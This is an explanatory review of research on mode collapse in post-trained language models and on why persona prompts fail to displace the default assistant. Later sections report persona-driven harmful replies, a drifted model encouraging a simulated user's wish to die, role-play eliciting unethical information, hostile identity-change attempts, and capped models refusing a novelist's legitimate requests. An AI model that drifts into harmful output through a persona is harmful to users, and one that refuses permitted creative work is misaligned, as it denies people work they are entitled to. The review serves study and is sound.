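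The researchers then gave each model a list of its 20 most frequent names and told it not to use them. The banned names almost disappeared, but new ones took their place. Gemma used Hemlock 44 times. Llama 3.3 70B had rarely named its characters, but with the list in its prompt it started naming them and used Zorvath 78 times. Across the models, the share of characters in German stories who had a real German first name fell from 42.7% to 8.7%. A game studio that bans Elara can therefore expect the model to overuse another name, because it still concentrates on whichever names remain most likely.

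### Raters who prefer the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace mode collapse to the people who compare replies for preference training. Their argument has four steps:

1. People like text that is familiar and easy to process. Psychologists have found, for example, that people come to like things simply by seeing them often.
2. When two replies are equally good, raters therefore tend to prefer the more typical one.
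3. A reward model trained on their choices gives typical text a bonus on top of its quality.
4. Training a model to earn that reward makes replies that were already likely even more likely. Where many replies are equally good, the bonus decides between them.

To test the second step, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how typical each reply was by its probability under a base model. The more probable reply tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated weight of typicality, α, was 0.57 ± 0.07 with the Llama 3.1 405B base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

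Equally correct replies can still differ in quality. One may be clearer or more complete, and base models may give clearer text a higher probability. Raters would then be rewarding clarity rather than familiarity. This distinction matters less for variety than it seems to, because the reward rises with base-model probability either way.

The remaining steps are mathematical. Write the reward for reply *y* to prompt *x* as its true quality plus the bonus for typicality:

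$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, which the argument takes to be the base model. RLHF looks for the model π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL term measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. This problem has a known solution:

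$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Substituting the reward turns the typicality bonus into an extra factor of $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, which leaves

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When raters favour typical text, training therefore raises the original probabilities to a power greater than 1. Suppose Tom has three equally good things to say to a shipmate with a fever, and α is twice β, so γ is 3. The quality term is the same for all three, so it cancels out.

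| Tom's reply | Before | Cubed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lie down. I'll bring broth." | 50% | 0.125 | 78% |
| "Sweat it out." | 30% | 0.027 | 17% |
| "Tell the mate you're no use today." | 20% | 0.008 | 5% |

The collision probability rises from 0.38 to 0.64, and the effective number of choices falls from 2.6 to 1.6. This can happen even if no rater dislikes the third reply, because a slight preference for familiar replies is enough when β is small.

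The derivation establishes the direction of the effect, but the measured weights of 0.57 and 0.65 aren't enough to work out how large γ is in practice. They come from the log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole reply. If the bonus depended on the average per token, the exponent for replies of *L* tokens would be 1 + α/(β*L*), and training would sharpen a choice between long replies much less than a choice between short ones. Developers also choose different values of β.

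### Narrowing without biased raters

The same objective can narrow a model's output even if α is zero. Its solution multiplies the original ratio of two replies' probabilities by $\exp((r_1 - r_2)/\beta)$. If the replies start out equally likely, their rewards differ by 0.1, and β is 0.05, the ratio becomes $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1. When the model gives one of these two replies, it then gives the one with the higher reward 88% of the time.

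*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites an analysis by GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), which found that the solution concentrates on a narrow set of replies under common reward settings and both usual forms of the KL penalty. The penalty alone therefore does not preserve the original variety. In principle, researchers could distinguish this cause from the typicality bonus by looking at replies with exactly equal rewards, which keep their original proportions if the reward includes no such bonus. But reward models give slightly different scores to almost any two replies, so the two causes are hard to separate in a trained model.

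Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximising reward is itself the problem and that a KL penalty only pushes back against it. In an idealised version of training without the penalty, the balance between replies *i* and *j* changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where *a* is a reply's reward minus the current average. The formula multiplies each reply's advantage by its probability, so common replies gain faster. Take replies with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and let the first two earn a reward of 1 and the last earn 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both good replies have an advantage of 0.2. The right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the more common good reply pulls away from the other one.

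In Sinha and colleagues' equation, equal rewards make every advantage zero, so nothing changes. This contradicts their conclusion that collapse happens even when all rewards are equal. The drift requires some worse replies for comparison, and it slows as those become rare. In one of their experiments, a program moving around a grid had several equally good destinations and learned to go to only one. When the researchers divided each reward by how often the program reached that destination, it learned to visit them all. Their other tests involved hypothesis puzzles and molecules, so they provide no direct evidence about conversation.

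### Where in training the variety goes

If preference training were the main cause of similar replies, most of the loss of diversity should occur at that stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* with 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers release a copy after each stage. Each version answered every prompt 16 times, across 15 tasks from arithmetic to story writing.

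The versions belong to three groups, all built from the same base model. The Think models learned from reasoning written by only two other models. The Instruct models learned from a broader mix of sources. The RL-Zero models had reinforcement learning without prior instruction tuning or preference training, mostly on tasks such as mathematics and programming where a program can check the answer. The table gives the change in diversity of meaning at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

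| Group | Instruction tuning | Preference training (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In both groups that went through all three training stages, variety fell most during instruction tuning, before preference training began. Preference training then reduced variety by a further 23 points in the Instruct models, which had more left to lose. By the end, the average Vendi score for 16 replies had fallen from about 3.4 to 1.8.

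Olmo's preference pairs came largely from other models rather than from human raters, so human taste could have caused the loss of variety at the preference stage only indirectly. A model that judges replies may have learned a preference for typical text from people.

The difference between Think and Instruct suggests that the sources of the training examples matter, but the comparison is confounded because the developers started the Instruct models from the instruction-tuned Think model. The Instruct models regained part of the variety that Think had lost, which may be due to the broader data or to further training. The RL-Zero models had no KL penalty and still kept 93% of their variety on average, which is evidence against the idea that maximising reward quickly ruins variety. On school arithmetic, however, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct model's variety by 37 points.

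Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, used a different test and found losses at every stage. They told a model to choose between options with stated probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, then measured how far the distribution of 200 answers was from the target, on a scale from 0 (perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). In the older OLMo 2, the distance rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning.

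Preference training isn't necessary for this effect. Mistral 7B's score rose from 0.20 to 0.45, and its developers describe instruction tuning but no RLHF. Not all extra training causes the effect, either. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on much more code, without instruction tuning, scored 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.540.

Hamilton and Mimno, cited by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, traced one open model's recurring stories about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Those stories explain why the model keeps writing about Elias, without any theory of reward. If one or two models wrote most of the role-play examples a new model learned from, it could pick up the way they portray a ship's cook in the same way.

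### Lost variety and lost mistakes

Training makes replies more alike partly by removing errors. A base model that attempts a sum 16 times may give several different wrong answers, and training that removes them reduces variety without making the replies worse. To see how much of the decline in diversity this explains, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again using only the correct answers. The table shows how much of the decline remained.

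| Task | Share of the decline left among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 57–64% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

Stories have no correct answer, so the researchers couldn't sort them in this way. The Vendi score for stories fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 after post-training. A model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons, though such judges may also favor familiar text. The change would probably please readers who each see one story, but not an editor who reads all 16 and finds them similar.

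The wording of the stories became more varied while their meanings converged. A measure of how many different word sequences the Think model used rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A developer who checks Tom only for repeated phrases could therefore miss the problem, because the model can keep offering broth in different words.

### The chat template

Applications usually wrap each message in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with the full template and as plain text. Plain text produced more varied replies in 41 of 45 comparisons. When Llama 3 8B completed short stories from one collection, its diversity score was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. In another test, 1,024 requests for a random piece of news produced overwhelmingly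 science stories with the template. Without it, the stories also covered sport, health and politics.

Yun and colleagues also tried two other versions, one that replaced the markers with meaningless ones and one that kept only the words "user" and "assistant". Both still gave clearly less varied replies than plain text.

The model is the same with and without the template, so the habit can't come from the template. The template seems to cue habits learned in post-training, where the same markers came before every example answer. This fits the idea that a model continues text as whichever speaker is plausible. After the assistant's turn marker, the most plausible speaker is the assistant, and Tom's lines follow that marker too. However, the study didn't test assigned characters, and its models are old and mostly small. Its diversity scores also don't measure how much of the extra variety came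 from weak or irrelevant replies.

Changing the format doesn't always make replies more varied. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning first, accuracy on verifiable tasks fell by up to 32 points and almost no variety returned.

### When a model is too varied

Fine-tuning doesn't always leave a model too uniform. Skobelev and colleagues divide a model's collision probability by the human one:

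$$R = \frac{C_{\text{model}}}{C_{\text{people}}}$$

A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied than people. On programming problems, where the researchers compared the structure of programs rather than exact matches, two small instruction-tuned Qwen models were more varied than human programmers and two Gemma models were less varied. The median ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64. Some of the variety in the Qwen programs may have come from errors, because the human programs had all passed their tests while the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

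The same four models also answered survey questions as members of demographic groups, defined by details such as age, sex and education. Three of them were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The researchers then fine-tuned all four on real people's answers. Small amounts of data made the most varied model more uniform, but beyond about 3,000 examples every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. Fine-tuning on human programs also moved the programming ratios toward 1, whether they had started above or below it.

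Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap in collision probability can't exceed a limit set by how far the model *q* is from the human distribution *p*:

$$\lvert C(p) - C(q) \rvert \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

If a model is trained to match people's replies and does so closely enough, its replies will be about as varied as theirs. Preference training aims for replies that score well, so more data and better optimisation will not necessarily bring the variety of a model's replies closer to the human level.

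### Asking for several replies at once

*Verbalized Sampling* is named after a remedy that needs no training. The prompt asks the model for, say, five replies with their probabilities, and a program picks one. The researchers reason that a request for one joke has a single most typical answer, while the most typical answer to a request for several jokes is a varied set. The table gives average diversity scores out of 100 for several models.

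| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

People noticed the difference too. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of jokes 1.83 when the model wrote one joke at a time, 2.93 when it wrote a list, and 3.01 when it added probabilities to the list. For stories, the list barely changed the rating (from 2.74 to 2.76), but adding probabilities raised it to 3.06. Larger models gained more than smaller ones.

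So most of the improvement for jokes came from asking for a list. Liu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from the probabilities. They collected 50 answers to each open-ended question and measured the total quality of the distinct answers as a percentage of the best possible total.

| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List every answer you can think of | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| The same, with probabilities | 9.2% | 8.7% |
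| A system prompt based on *Verbalized Sampling* | 9.1% | 7.3% |

Their lists were open-ended rather than limited to five, which may explain why the plain request did so well. In the study by Jang and colleagues, a list of examples and a set of probabilities each reduced the distance from the target to 0.03, compared with 0.52 when the model gave one answer at a time. Both may help simply because the earlier answers are in the model's context when it writes the next one.

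Liu and colleagues found that the quality of answers fell as a list went on, and that answers requested one at a time were better on average. Writing five candidate replies for every turn would also make Tom several times as expensive to run. The method is more practical for a single detail such as a name. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had models write stories with blanks for the names and then propose five sets of names with probabilities, which reduced repeated names by 89%. Keeping a running count of the names already used, and avoiding the common ones, brought the reduction to 95%. A prompt alone can't keep this count, because the model has no access to the names it used in other stories.

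Newer models have not clearly recovered the lost variety on their own. When Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers from each model with the list prompt, GPT-5.4 gave an average of 27 distinct answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 24, compared with 28 for the much older GPT-4o mini. The newer models' answers were better, however.

### From jokes to characters

Most of these experiments concern jokes, stories, sums and general questions. *Verbalized Sampling* includes one of the few tests with assigned characters. Each model played a persona based on a participant in a real experiment, while another model tried to persuade it to give part of a small payment to charity. Requesting several replies at each turn brought the spread of donations closer to that of the human participants. With this method, GPT-4.1 matched a small Llama model fine-tuned on the human conversations. The replies became more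 varied but remained harder to read than people's. The test measured donations and language, not whether each reply suited its persona.

Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o survey personas consisting of six facts: race, sex, age, education, income and political party. They tested 100 combinations of persona and question, asking each 50 times, and in 57% of them the model gave the same answer every time. Many people who share the same six facts disagree with one another, although a single person would mostly repeat the same answer. Averaged over 100 personas, the answers reproduced the range of opinion in the real survey less accurately (a distance of 0.46) than the model's direct estimate of how the public had answered (0.22).

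In role-play, a character should give roughly the same answer each time someone asks about a fever, since too much variety would make the character inconsistent, but different characters should answer differently. Repeating one prompt measures variety within a character, whereas generic replies are a lack of variety between characters. A model that gave each character its own fixed line, suited to nobody else, would show severe mode collapse but produce no generic replies.

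The typicality argument also explains sameness better than politeness. In the formula, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability of a reply given the whole prompt, including Tom's description. Raising it to a power favours what a ship's cook would most typically say, which could well be closer to the stage pirate of reply B than to the polite list of reply A. To get reply A, training must also have made the assistant's manner likely whatever the description says. Raters who reward that manner in every context could cause this through the quality term, and so could example answers that all share it. Either would reduce steerability as well as variety.

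Researchers could separate the two by having the base, instruction-tuned and preference-trained versions of one model play the same hundred characters, then measuring how much each version's replies vary within a character and between characters. Karouzos and colleagues had suitable models, but their 15 tasks did not include role-play.

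## Why an instruction to play a role does not fully override the assistant

A narrow default would do no harm if a persona prompt could replace it. A developer who wants Tom, the curt ship's cook, has no reason to mind that the model writes polite lists like reply A when it has no character to play. The default becomes a problem when the model keeps writing this way despite a five-sentence description of Tom. Either post-training has weakened the model's ability to take on other characters, or the model still has that ability but falls back on the assistant's habits.

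*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes default collapse, in which replies to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective, from steerability loss, in which instructions to take a different perspective work less well.

### Training toward one side

The researchers used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open. The questions cover six pairs of values, and the researchers trained a separate copy of each model toward each value, for twelve copies per model. They tested the copies on questions left out of training, including all those on two topics, work and family.

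Each copy took three tests. The default test takes no side. The steering test describes one value as a principle and tells the model to answer by it, even if the model would otherwise recommend something else. The recognition test gives the same description but only asks which answer expresses it. On the last two, a question counts as passed only if the model gets both sides right. These are the averages for Llama 3.1, trained on example answers:

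| Stage | Trained side chosen by default | Both sides followed when told | Both sides recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided training | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After recognition training | 90% | 95% | 94% |

The first figure is 50% by construction, because half the runs train toward each side. Steerability fell to 27% after only 48 training steps, and the loss was about as severe on work and family questions as on the others.

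A model's default can collapse without the model losing steerability. When Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, the default collapsed almost completely at every setting, but steerability stayed above 80% with the strongest penalty for moving away from the original model and fell below 25% with the weakest. So a developer could in principle build a model that has a firm default and can still be steered.

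The preferences do not have to be unanimous either. In RLHF runs on Llama 3.1 with the weakest penalty, the model chose the trained side by default on 92% of questions when all the preference labels agreed, and on 93% when a quarter of them favored the other side. With a 55–45 split, it still chose the trained side on 70% of questions.

The loss of steerability is much smaller when the model writes freely. A judge rated free-text answers from Llama 3.1 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested side. When the request went against the training, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. The same copies almost never picked the requested option in multiple choice, but their free-text answers still argued for it, less firmly than before.

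### Failing to recognise the requested view

A model that refuses an instruction should still be able to identify the answer it was asked to give. In these runs, recognition fell along with steerability, and recognition failed on most of the questions where steering failed. Dierking and colleagues therefore conclude that the models mostly couldn't identify the requested view, and that refusal accounts for a small share of the loss in steerability.

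Further training the collapsed Llama models only on recognition questions, for both sides, brought steerability back to 95%. By default, the models still took the side favored by the one-sided training on 90% of questions. They also followed instructions in free text at least as well as they had before the one-sided training.

The repair has limitations that the table doesn't show. The researchers acknowledge that the extra training may have taught the models to use the description in general, because the recognition and steering prompts share most of their wording. One repaired copy gave valid free-text answers only 21% of the time, and the researchers ran each configuration only once.

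Some of the figures also fit the recognition explanation badly, since they show that following an instruction doesn't simply depend on what the recognition test measures. Before any one-sided training, Llama failed the recognition test on 24% of questions but the steering test on only 12%, so it could follow both sides on at least half of the questions where it failed the recognition test. In a smaller test on political survey questions, one-sided training raised recognition from 13% to 33% while steerability fell from 46% to 31%.

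### How far values stand in for characters

Only one of the five sentences about Tom, the one about doctors, expresses a value, and a choice between two sensible actions doesn't test the other four. A steering prompt in these experiments also states the principle that should decide the answer, while a model playing Tom has to work out that his distrust of doctors is relevant to a burnt hand.

Recognition may matter less for characters too. In the tests of historical figures described earlier, models often recognised that a character couldn't know something and then had the character say it anyway.

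The direction of the effect probably carries over to commercial models. Training made the model worse at expressing the view it opposed, while instructions to express the favoured view worked as well as before in free text. Assistant training favours warmth, order and cooperation, so it should make a curt cook harder to play than a butler. That fits the personality tests in which GPT-4o played agreeable people well and disagreeable ones badly. The size of the loss is weak evidence about commercial models, because developers combine many objectives in post-training, while these runs pursued a single objective until the model always expressed the favoured view by default.

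### Playing an ordinary user

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested how well assistants play the user. They gave each model a general goal and told it to act as a human user, spread its request over several messages, avoid wordiness and make the occasional typo. For comparison, they trained their own models to predict the user's side of about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations. The larger one, UserLM-8b, started from a Llama 3 base model.

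| Measure | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 66.10% | 74.42% | 94.55% | 94.01% |
| Words copied from the stated goal (lower is better) | 9.66% | 7.68% | 2.69% | 1.68% |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did (F1 score) | 15.31 | 1.38 | 63.54 | – |
| Probability of human authorship, by the detector Pangram | 0.04% | 3.31% | 80.21% | 90.15% |
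| Staying in the user's role | 80.20% | 38.85% | 93.95% | – |
| Keeping to the original request | 88.70% | 70.95% | 94.65% | – |

The most telling test checks whether the simulated user stays in role. GPT-4o, as the user, asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o supplied one 61% of the time, even though it was playing the person who wanted to know. In the last test, the assistant suggests changing the subject, and GPT-4o often agreed.

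Results from Naous and colleagues suggest that a stronger assistant isn't reliably a better simulated user. They go further and conclude that better assistants make worse simulated users, but their table supports this only in part. GPT-4o did worse than its smaller version at staying in role, keeping to its request and ending conversations, but better on the other three measures. Of two Llama assistants, the larger was worse at staying in role but better at keeping to its request. The test of staying in role also has no human baseline, and a real person asked for the answer might well guess.

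A second line of evidence comes from perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. After training on user messages, an 8-billion-parameter base model reached a perplexity of 14.9 or lower on conversations from a different collection, while an assistant of the same size reached only 27.25. So assistant training had an effect that roughly a million training examples of user messages didn't remove. Before the training on user messages, though, the assistants predicted users better than the base models did, perhaps because they had already been trained on the chat format.

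An assistant's test results depend on which model simulates the user. GPT-4o, as the assistant, completed 74.6% of mathematics and programming tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues attribute the drop to UserLM-8b's more realistic behaviour. But some of it is probably because UserLM-8b passed on less of the necessary information (76.7%, against 84.7% for GPT-4o) and was far more likely to invent demands, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. The test included no human users, so we don't know which figure is closer to the assistant's success rate with real people. In the customer-service comparison described earlier, UserLM-8b's style was no closer to real customers' than that of ordinary assistants.

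### Is the assistant a character too?

Shanahan and colleagues describe a base model as speaking for whoever fits the text so far. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist extends this idea to the assistant in the essay *The Void* (2025), arguing that AI researchers invented the assistant as a character and left much of the character undefined, so the model has to fill in the rest. Minder and colleagues summarise Anthropic's persona selection model as the view that a model learns a wide range of personas from its training text and that post-training builds the assistant from them.

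On this view, Tom and the assistant are the same kind of thing, and the model gives a generic reply when the text makes the assistant a more plausible speaker than Tom. To prevent this, a persona prompt has to outweigh everything that points to the assistant, including the chat markers, the request for help and all the examples in post-training.

If the assistant inherits its traits from personas in the training text, adding a suitable persona to that text should change the assistant. Minder and colleagues tested this by inserting short first-person reflections, written to follow a set of stated values, into about a tenth of the training documents for a 3-billion-parameter model. All versions then had the same post-training. When choosing between actions in moral dilemmas, models trained on the reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while models trained on them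 only near the end of the text-prediction phase, or not at all, ranked learning and creativity highest.

This would also happen if early training left lasting traces, with no personas involved. A result more specific to the theory is that the benefits shrank when the post-training examples didn't match the persona in the reflections, as one would expect if post-training has to attach the assistant to a persona that already exists.

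One objection to the character view is that it can explain anything, because someone can always name a character who would have given the model's reply. Another is that the assistant has an advantage over other characters. Tom exists only in the prompt, while post-training has changed the model itself. If post-training only selected the assistant and left the other characters intact, the one-sided training on values shouldn't have stopped Llama from recognising the opposite view. Llama's quick recovery suggests that much of this ability had survived, so "selection" may be roughly right, but the assistant is much harder to override than the word implies.

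### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* gives the pull toward the assistant a measurable form. Three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each role answered 240 questions under five different system prompts, and a judge picked out the replies that were in character. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity over those replies to get one vector per role, and did the same for replies with no role. The axis is the difference between the default vector and the average of the role vectors:

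$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar{h}_r$$

A reply's position on the axis is how far the model's internal activity during that reply extends in this direction. The axis isn't just a product of the subtraction, because the researchers found nearly the same one in all three models when they looked only for the direction along which the roles differ most. Reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards and ghosts were at the other.

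Moving a model along the axis changes how it plays a role. When Qwen was told to play an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that it was a language model developed by Alibaba. After the researchers pushed its activity away from the assistant end, it replied that it was born in São Paulo. The models tended to become theatrical when pushed further, and two of the three turned to mystical prose. Researchers can therefore partly adjust how much the assistant affects a role, but moving a model away from the assistant does not ensure that it plays the right character.

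The researchers also applied the axis to base models, which have not been trained as assistants. Pushing these models toward the assistant end made them complete "My job is to" more often as a therapist or consultant would, and less often with a religious purpose. This supports the claim that the assistant draws on characters the base model already had.

### Drift in both directions

*The Assistant Axis* uses "drift" to mean movement away from the assistant persona. This happened mainly when a simulated user was distressed or pressed the model about its own consciousness. A model playing a character tends instead to drift back toward its default behaviour.

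Both could arise because each message shifts the model toward the kind of speaker who usually answers such messages. A request for a checklist suits the assistant, while a confession or a question about what the model feels suits a different speaker. In support of this, the content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply.

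In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play a broker who sells inside information. Questions about the broker's background moved the model further from its assistant persona, and requests to explain how to research investments moved it back. After enough explanations, it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns, although it had consistently given unethical information before. If requests for help generally move a model back toward the assistant, that would also explain why models lose their characters faster when users ask for recipes and travel plans than when users interview them.

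This rule about the latest message does not explain all of the drift. Characters also faded in the interviews, even though questions about a character's childhood should have kept the model from reverting to the assistant. In hours-long programming sessions, most models became less like assistants, although every message was about work that should have kept them in that role. The latest message seems to have a strong influence, alongside others that act more slowly. A useful test would be a long conversation between Tom and a grieving shipmate, where the rule predicts that the model won't revert to the assistant, even if it stops playing Tom.

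### What a persona keeps of the assistant

A single axis can't show whether Tom replaces the assistant or is added to it. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Many Are My Names* with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many corresponding to recognisable ideas. They compared Gemma 3 4B in three settings: as the default assistant, as one of four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy), and as the writer of a story with characters in it. To learn what a feature does, they amplified or suppressed it and had a model judge describe the change in the text.

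Much of the assistant remained active when the model played a persona. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for every persona, including a dog. A feature for the model's identity as Gemma, a language model, was active in 11% to 68% of samples depending on the persona, but in no more than 2.2% of stories. The personas grew more distinct in later layers, as features for tone and subject matter became more numerous.

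Danilov and colleagues also found two features that help distinguish speaking as a character from speaking about one. The features mark a state they call Immersive Simulation Mode. One feature was active in 4% of samples from the default assistant, 45% from the teacher, at least 97% from the other personas, and all of the stories. When the researchers suppressed both features, the model sounded like an assistant trying to play a character, which is roughly the fault in reply D, where Tom recites his own description.

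The same feature sometimes switched on with no role assigned, mostly when the user expressed strong emotion. It was active in 23% of samples for one kind of message about stress, and the assistant could then become theatrical. Distressed users also push models away from the assistant end of the axis, which links the two directions of drift. The switch was immediate in Gemma but developed over several turns in Llama 3.1 8B.

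The personas and story characters may have differed because every persona was replying to an emotional message from a user, while nobody was talking to the story characters. Features for comforting people and offering help might appear in any character replying to someone upset. That wouldn't explain the feature about being Gemma, but a story in which a character comforts a visitor would be a fairer comparison. The personas' system prompts also said little more than "You are" and a name or description, so a fuller description might displace more of the assistant.

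If the researchers' interpretation is right, the model adds Tom to an assistant that is still partly there. That would explain why ordinary requests for help bring the assistant back so easily, and it would mean that the simple version of the character view, in which Tom replaces the assistant, is wrong.

### Training the identity in

Some developers don't want a role-play instruction to fully override the assistant. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks the behaviours that the company wanted from its first open model. No system prompt, developer or user may override the top two, which are safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant. Style preferences are at the bottom, and instructions can override them, much like OpenAI's defaults.

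The company trained the model's identity in two steps. First, it used example conversations in which the model described itself correctly. These made up 0.48% of the conversations in this part of the training, and half of them had a generic system prompt. The company then used reinforcement learning on both ordinary questions about who the model was and hostile attempts to change its identity, with a judge scoring the answers. According to the report, it did this because departures from the assistant persona predict misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions.

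The effect on role-play depends largely on what the judge counts as an attack. "Who are you?" is a fair question to ask Tom, and "Tom, ship's cook" is the right answer. If training rewards "I'm an AI assistant" whenever somebody asks, the character's name will be the first part of the persona the model drops. A judge would harm role-play less if it distinguished playing a harmless part from denying being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know.

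### Characters with bad morals

The conflict is sharpest when the character is supposed to do wrong. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents models with nearly 24,000 dilemmas that set a role's interests against ordinary ethics. In one, a trade compliance officer must decide whether to report a minor breach that could delay an urgent shipment. The model explains its choice, and a judge sorts the reply into one of four groups, based on which side it chose and whether it considered the other. The table shows results for some of the 17 models.

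| Model | Role wins outright | Role wins after weighing | Ethics wins after weighing | Ethics wins outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 30% | 27% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 8% | 11% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini | 6% | 21% | 66% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19% | 4% | 29% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 3% | 69% | 19% |

Twelve of the 17 models chose the ethical action more often than the one their role called for, and making the dilemmas harder changed little. The choice alone doesn't show whether a reply was in character. An officer who worries about the shipment and then reports the breach may be convincing, and GPT-5 mini's typical reply was closer to this than DeepSeek-V3.2's.

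The benchmark probably overstates the problem. GPT-4o wrote the role's values to oppose the ethical ones, so the answer counted as correct for a compliance officer can be to ignore compliance. Most of the roles are ordinary occupations, and most people in them would often act ethically. To show how much of the pattern comes from safety training, Lai and colleagues would need to test the models on the same dilemmas without a role and collect answers from people in those jobs.

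Villains are a harder case because they are meant to do wrong. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) introduced the Moral RolePlay benchmark to study this tension. According to Lai and colleagues, it mainly scores how well the model portrays a character, such as through language and behaviour, rather than how it decides between competing values. Those decisions need testing too, because Isolde, the ruthless character from the decision tests, backed down when the story called for force.

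There is a good case for accepting somewhat weaker role-play for the sake of safety. In *The Assistant Axis*, prompts that gave the model a harmful persona led to harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without a persona. The further a role took the model from the assistant, the more likely the model was to answer a harmful question in the next turn (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). The role also mattered, since a model playing a demon gave more harmful answers than one playing an angel at a similar distance from the assistant. Even with no role assigned, a model that had drifted from the assistant encouraged a simulated user's wish to die.

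The researchers' remedy, activation capping, stops the model from moving too far. Whenever its internal activity *h* falls below a threshold τ along the axis *v*, the method makes up the difference:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

If *v* has length 1, the threshold is 5, and the current value is 2, the formula adds 3*v*. Values above 5 don't change. Capping several layers at once reduced harmful replies to those persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

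None of those four tests measures role-play, so it is unknown how much capping harms a model's ability to play characters. In the example of the broker who sold inside information, Qwen still accepted the part with the cap in place, but it refused the requests or suggested legal alternatives. That is a good response to a user who wants to trade on the tips, but it doesn't serve someone writing a crime novel.

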